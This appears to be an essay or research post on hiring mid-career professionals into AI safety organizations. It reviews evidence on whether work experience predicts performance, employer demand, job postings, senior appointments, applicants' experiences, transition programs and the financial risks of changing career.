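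One reader objected that the study estimated effects from only seven people who had worked at large technology companies. West replied that the centre had wanted a quick way to spot promising candidates and hadn't found one. That conclusion is reasonable, and it counts against rules such as "five years' experience required". It is much weaker evidence about the jobs in dispute, since management skill is harder to test than programming. Experienced engineers who apply to a charity may also differ from those who stay in better-paid jobs. As with the larger study, nobody reported how well the people hired later performed.

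### What ordinary employers have found

Research on ordinary employers does measure performance after hiring, but it gives the critics less support than they might expect. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. Across 44 of them, with 11,785 people, the correlation between experience gained before joining and later job performance was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counting only experience relevant to the new job raised it to 0.07. Experience had no correlation with whether people left.

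With a correlation of 0.06, an employer who always picks the more experienced of two random workers will pick the better performer only about 52 times in 100, assuming both experience and performance follow a bell curve. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when workers had just started, as the critics would expect, but that finding comes from a small subset of the studies.

Most of these studies measured the quantity of experience, not its quality. In a post for the LSE Business Review, the researchers point out that having held a job doesn't show someone did it well, and that the same title can mean different work in different organizations. They recommend structured interviews, cognitive tests and tests of judgment in realistic situations as better predictors. In a Florida State University press release, *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van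 Iddekinge says employers shouldn't ignore experience but should find better ways to measure it.

These studies can also make experience look less useful than it would be among all applicants, because they follow only people who got the job, and an employer who hires someone with little experience has usually seen another strength. The critics' strongest cases also involve people with no training at all. Someone who has never kept accounts differs much more from an accountant with five years' experience than that accountant does from one with fifteen, and a correlation across ordinary hires mostly reflects the smaller kind of difference.

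The the closest study to the test described at the start is Bidwell's (2011) *Paying More to Get Less*, which used personnel records of 5,260 workers at an American investment bank from 2003 to 2009. It compared workers the bank had promoted with workers it had hired from outside into similar jobs, matching them by rank, type of work and division. The promoted workers got better performance ratings for the first two years. At the start of a job, they had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher overall ranking and about 2.4 times the odds of a higher score for contribution, the measure closest to objective results. After two years, the two groups' ratings converged, and the outside hires never did significantly better.

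The outside hires had more experience and education than promoted workers, and the bank initially paid them around 18 percent more. They were also dismissed at a 61 percent higher rate and resigned at a 21 percent higher rate. Bidwell checked whether the groups converged only because weak hires left, and found that individuals improved, most likely as they learned how the bank worked. This suggests that local knowledge is valuable and that outsiders can acquire it, but that this takes a couple of years rather than the weeks some AI safety managers think are enough.

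Outside hires at the bank were much more likely than internal movers to get a below-median rating but only slightly less likely to get the highest one. The bank's main problem was a larger number of poor hires, which better selection could reduce. Each poor hire would do far more harm to a group of ten people than to a bank.

The comparison fits EA and AI safety organizations imperfectly, because Bidwell's insiders already worked for the same employer. A graduate of an AI safety fellowship who joins a policy group knows the field but not the group's staff or systems, so in that sense they are also an outside hire. A closer parallel may be the bank's recruits who came through employee referrals. They got higher overall rankings than its other outside hires, but showed no significant advantage in contribution or competence. Recruits from search firms and employment agencies did worse than both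 referred workers and people who had written in. This gives modest support to hiring through personal networks, and it gives small organizations reason to doubt that a headhunter will solve their management problems.

In Bidwell's study, workers whom the bank promoted and moved to a different unit or type of job at the same time did worse than other internal movers, and often little better than outside hires. They made up only 3 percent of the data, so the estimates are rough. Many AI safety managers resemble these workers. A researcher who becomes head of operations, for example, takes on a more senior role and a different type of job at once. Knowing the organization helps with part of the new job, but the researcher still has to learn to manage budgets, contracts and staff.

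None of this research measures whether people work better when they share an organization's mission, or the effect of *person-organization fit*, the match between a worker's values and the employer's. An AI safety group also can't take its goal for granted the way a bank can. Bidwell's records could show a trader's losses, but not value drift.

Small organizations also have fewer people to promote. A bank can compare an outside candidate with several employees who have worked one rank below, while a group of twelve may have to choose between an outsider and a 26-year-old who has never managed anyone. Bidwell's results don't show that the 26-year-old would do better, but they suggest that the outsider may need up to two years to become fully effective, which is a long time for an employer who thinks the next five years will be decisive.

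## How hiring has changed and what it means for mid-career applicants

By 2026, employers in AI safety were openly asking for experienced people. Mid-career applicants also need to know whether these employers advertise jobs for experienced people and whether outsiders get them. There is plenty of evidence about what employers say, some about what they advertise, and very little about whom they hire.

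### What employers say they need

80,000 Hours cites two surveys of AI safety employers, its own and a grantmaker's. In both, employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior program manager. 80,000 Hours expects the shortage to get worse. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years on the risks of advanced AI, and small groups can't use that much money well without people who know how to run larger ones.

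It is less clear how much such people need to know about AI. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* relayed the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. It said that people who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI. The later career review calls some knowledge of AI safety "critical". The two don't quite contradict each other, because a manager can study AI risk without having worked on AI, but anyone who read only the January post would expect to be hired more easily.

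MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the main shortage was of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so technical groups turn away promising beginners even when they have the money to hire them. AI tools add to the need for experienced people, because junior engineers often miss the design flaws that experienced engineers notice in AI-written code, and someone then has to rewrite it. The organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

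These changes favor senior applicants, but mostly those with experience in research and software. A hospital manager with twenty years' experience can't judge whether a junior researcher's experiment is worth running. The interviews suggest that such people have better prospects in roles that support researchers or manage projects across organizations, where demand was growing. Governance employers wanted candidates who had worked in government, because much of what officials know about timing, procedure and relationships can't be learned from reading. However, MATS Research held fewer interviews about governance, and it describes the whole project as a synthesis of impressions.

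Government experience can also count against an applicant. A forum commenter with more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people in AI safety that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly design responses to new problems without enough information or money, which is close to what AI safety groups say they want.

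The sources on demand are not very independent of each other. Kidd helped direct and edit the MATS interviews, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most of its sections rely heavily on Kidd and MATS. 80,000 Hours and MATS also exist to move people into the field. The shortage of senior staff is probably real, but fewer people have checked than the number of reports suggests.

### What they advertise

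One analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. The board tags each posting with the main skills it requires. The research tag appears on 43 percent of all postings and the management tag on 14 percent. The analyst identified 349 leadership roles by words such as "chief", "head" or "director" in the title. Of these, 52.4 percent had the management tag and 8.6 percent had the research tag.

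The analyst had expected many leadership jobs to require a research background. The tags list only the most important skills, so a director may still need to understand research even if the job isn't tagged for it. Closed hiring rounds, which probably fill many senior posts, also don't appear on the board. Even so, the advertisements offer little support for the habit of turning researchers into managers.

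The same data includes few openings for accountants and lawyers, even though employers accept outsiders most readily in these professions. Over three years, only 43 postings had the finance tag and 44 the legal tag, or about 1.2 percent each. More than half of the legal postings also listed policy or research skills, so many were probably not ordinary in-house legal jobs. Information security was far more common, with 683 postings, though nearly half were at large AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

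AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Of these, 46 percent had explicitly senior titles and 6 percent, about four jobs, were open to beginners. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four. Someone who joined an AI safety group straight from university could meet that median requirement by age 26.

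An organization that advertises a senior role may still fill it from within. For example, it might advertise for a head of operations and then choose its own 27-year-old program manager. 80,000 Hours reports that many employers train and promote early-career staff into senior posts because they struggle to find experienced people who understand their thinking. One expert said they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy.

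Neither dataset shows whether jobs have become more senior. The snapshot covers a single day, and the job-board analysis combines three years of postings without comparing the years.

### Whom they hire

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many senior posts go to outsiders. More basic figures are also lacking. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no good estimate since 2023 of how many people work full-time on AI safety. It reports that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Those figures show how fast the teams grew, but not whether the new hires were early in their careers or experienced.

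Organizations announce their executives, and several recent ones came from outside. The clearest case is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. On June 2, CAIS (2026) named Devin Kim, an early employee of the AI company xAI, as its president. It also announced a new institute on AI and national security under Isaac Harris, who served 23 years in the US Navy. The institute's chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, spent nearly two decades in federal service and had been acting Secretary of Commerce.

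Later that month, CAIS announced its head of public engagement in *Center for AI Safety Names Former Robinhood and Meta Executive Rochelle Nadhiri* (2026) and its head of operations in *Center for AI Safety Names Former Google Executive Phil Lau Vice President* (2026). CAIS's undated *Josué Estrada Joins Center for AI Safety as Chief Operating Officer* announced a hire from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization. Kim knew the AI industry well, but the others had worked mainly in government, communications and management. None of the announcements mentions involvement in EA groups or fellowships, though a press release might leave that out.

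Elsewhere, outsiders more often reached the top after learning about the field in another job. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* introduces an executive director who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Marron had joined the think tank in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement, so its leaders had seen her work before promoting her. They filled four other leadership posts internally at the same time.

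The Cooperative AI Foundation's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, took a similar route through a different employer. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that she had worked on road safety in East Africa and helped launch a cybersecurity program for New York City. She then spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She therefore had both outside experience and familiarity with the field when the foundation hired her.

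Funders have also hired senior policy people. In July, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, the co-founder of a Washington think tank, would take over most of its work on American AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that its grantmakers had little experience of policy work, but Coefficient Giving had funded the think tank from its early days and knew Watney well. In September, it hired Amanda Glassman from the Inter-American Development Bank for global health policy (*Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health*, 2026).

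These cases show that some employers will put an outsider in charge, including in roles that set strategy. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because CAIS accounts for a large share of the cases and organizations don't announce failed searches. Most of these outsiders also started too recently for anyone to know how well they have done.

### What applicants have found

A follow-up to the interview study of AI safety organizations covered hiring mainly from the applicants' side. It drew on 25 new interviews in 2026, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders of organizations or people who work in recruitment. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and health care. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

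Applicants faced a lot of competition. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. A hiring manager at another said that at least 20 candidates per round routinely looked ready to advance. If those 20 are about equally good and one gets the job, each has a 5 percent chance. Someone who reached that group in ten rounds would have only about a 40 percent chance of at least one offer. An applicant can therefore learn very little about their ability from several rejections in a row.

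Hiring can also take a long time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire. That preference is odd for a group that thinks it has only a few years, though it would be sensible for one that could wait.

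Nine applicants said they did not know which signals mattered to employers, and three organizations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested how well a candidate knew the community, such as which events they had attended. One product manager with ten years' experience was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

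Employers had reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and using independent judgment. A recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, probably because they had used AI to tailor the CVs to the job. These accounts fit the wider finding that years of experience predict performance poorly, and they help explain the long selection processes. But a work trial can also test the wrong thing, as it did for one applicant whose test centered on a different skill from the one in the job description.

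Seven of the 18 reached a point where carrying on felt unsustainable. Five had started their own projects, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because most of the 18 came forward after the authors' first article about problems in hiring, which probably attracted frustrated people. The counts also don't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

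80,000 Hours' job board manager has given another reason for the mismatch, which is that a field can need more people while its organizations lack the managers to absorb them. A critic replied that the field should then spend more on middle managers and training. The critic has a point, since experienced outsiders could supply some of the missing management. But a new manager takes up a leader's time for the first few months, and a small group may have only one or two leaders who can spare it.

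### Which jobs to try first

Well-defined operations jobs at larger organizations are a good first choice for most managers because these jobs require the least context. Communications and events work can also suit newcomers. A former official should start with governance groups, and an information security specialist should look at the large AI companies as well as nonprofits.

Some jobs with familiar titles are harder to enter than they look. An experienced corporate recruiter may find it hard to move into AI safety recruitment because, according to 80,000 Hours, a recruiting lead has to know the organization's priorities especially well to judge whether other people's views fit the mission. A chief of staff needs to predict how the chief executive would handle a situation. Someone who has run operations while a company grew from 30 people to 100 has the experience these organizations want,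 but may do better to join one level below the top, as Marron did at IAPS.

Technical groups usually want researchers, but research management may be an exception. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do it well if they are somewhat familiar with the research. Since some organizations have filled these posts from past fellowship cohorts, applicants should ask whether the employer has ever hired a research manager from elsewhere.

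### Getting context and a track record

Before applying, a newcomer should learn what the organization is trying to do, why it chose its approach and what its critics say. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. A former hospital manager could write about how hospitals report accidents and whether AI companies could do the same, which would show what they know and how they reason. Anyone who doesn't want to publish can attach an unpublished writing sample to an application.

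Short contracts give employers stronger evidence of a candidate's ability. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract and consulting work is an underused, low-risk way in, because the newcomer gains context and contacts while the employer sees what they can do. Such work can be hard to find at first, but it produces the evidence that MATS Research's interviewees trusted most, a recommendation from a colleague who had worked directly with the candidate. Some interviewees also proposed four-week work trials, which would suit a freelancer much better than a parent with a full-time job. The parent might manage a few hours of consulting a week instead.

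Several organizations run programs for people changing career, mostly free of charge. They vary in what they offer and in how much they reveal about results:

- **Successif** provides one-to-one advice, workshops and introductions to employers, with a focus on AI safety. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions* reports more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, which measures how much advice it gave rather than how many people found jobs.
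- **High Impact Professionals** runs a six-week online program that takes about four hours a week. By mid-2026, 79 of the 359 participants in its first seven rounds, or 22 percent, had moved into what High Impact Professionals calls high-impact careers.
- **The Centre for Effective Altruism** runs a four-day online program of 20 to 30 hours, and in autumn 2026 it offered a version for operations professionals and leaders of organizations. *Make your high-impact career pivot* gives an average rating of 8.9 out of 10 from participants and names employers of past graduates, but no placement rate.

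The 22 percent figure is the most informative of these, but it counts people working on any cause, including those who founded charities or joined the Malaria Consortium. Some of the 79 would have changed career anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many. In its 2025 results, High Impact Professionals removed a few previously counted career changes that never happened, which makes its other numbers somewhat more credible. Its directory lists over 4,500 professionals and about 290 organizations, roughly 15 people per organization, so being listed there is unlikely to be enough to get someone hired.

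BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tried teaching context more intensively. Its *Context Week* describes a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley that ended on September 3, 2026. The 24 participants read primary sources, argued assigned positions in debates and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. Defending views they may not hold should help newcomers avoid reducing each side to a few bullet points.

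### The financial risk

Changing careers can take a year or more. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes how a former school principal, who had also worked in evaluation and consulting, took a year to move into a full-time AI safety job. Unpaid projects and long applications are easiest for people with savings or a working partner. Three of the 18 professionals in the follow-up study had won transition grants or paid fellowships, but one person who made the move found the grants hard to understand from the outside.

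The job may not last, because many grants run for only one year. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews with senior people who check the safety of AI systems, argues that mid-career hires reasonably expect at least two years of secure funding. It also suggests that a pay cut of around 50 percent is the most an employer can reasonably ask, and that people who earn large bonuses or company shares may lose more, since nonprofits rarely offer either. Someone earning $150,000 a year who takes half pay for two years gives up $150,000 before tax, on top of whatever the job search cost.

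Applicants should ask how many months of funding the organization has in the bank, whether the rest depends on a single funder, and what happens to the post if a grant is not renewed. 80,000 Hours' advisers sometimes use the term "impact sabbatical" for a few years on lower pay before returning to the private sector. That works for a software manager whose skills stay in demand. It is riskier for a 55-year-old whose old employer will have filled the job by then, and who may do better to consult part-time until an organization offers a contract long enough to justify resigning.
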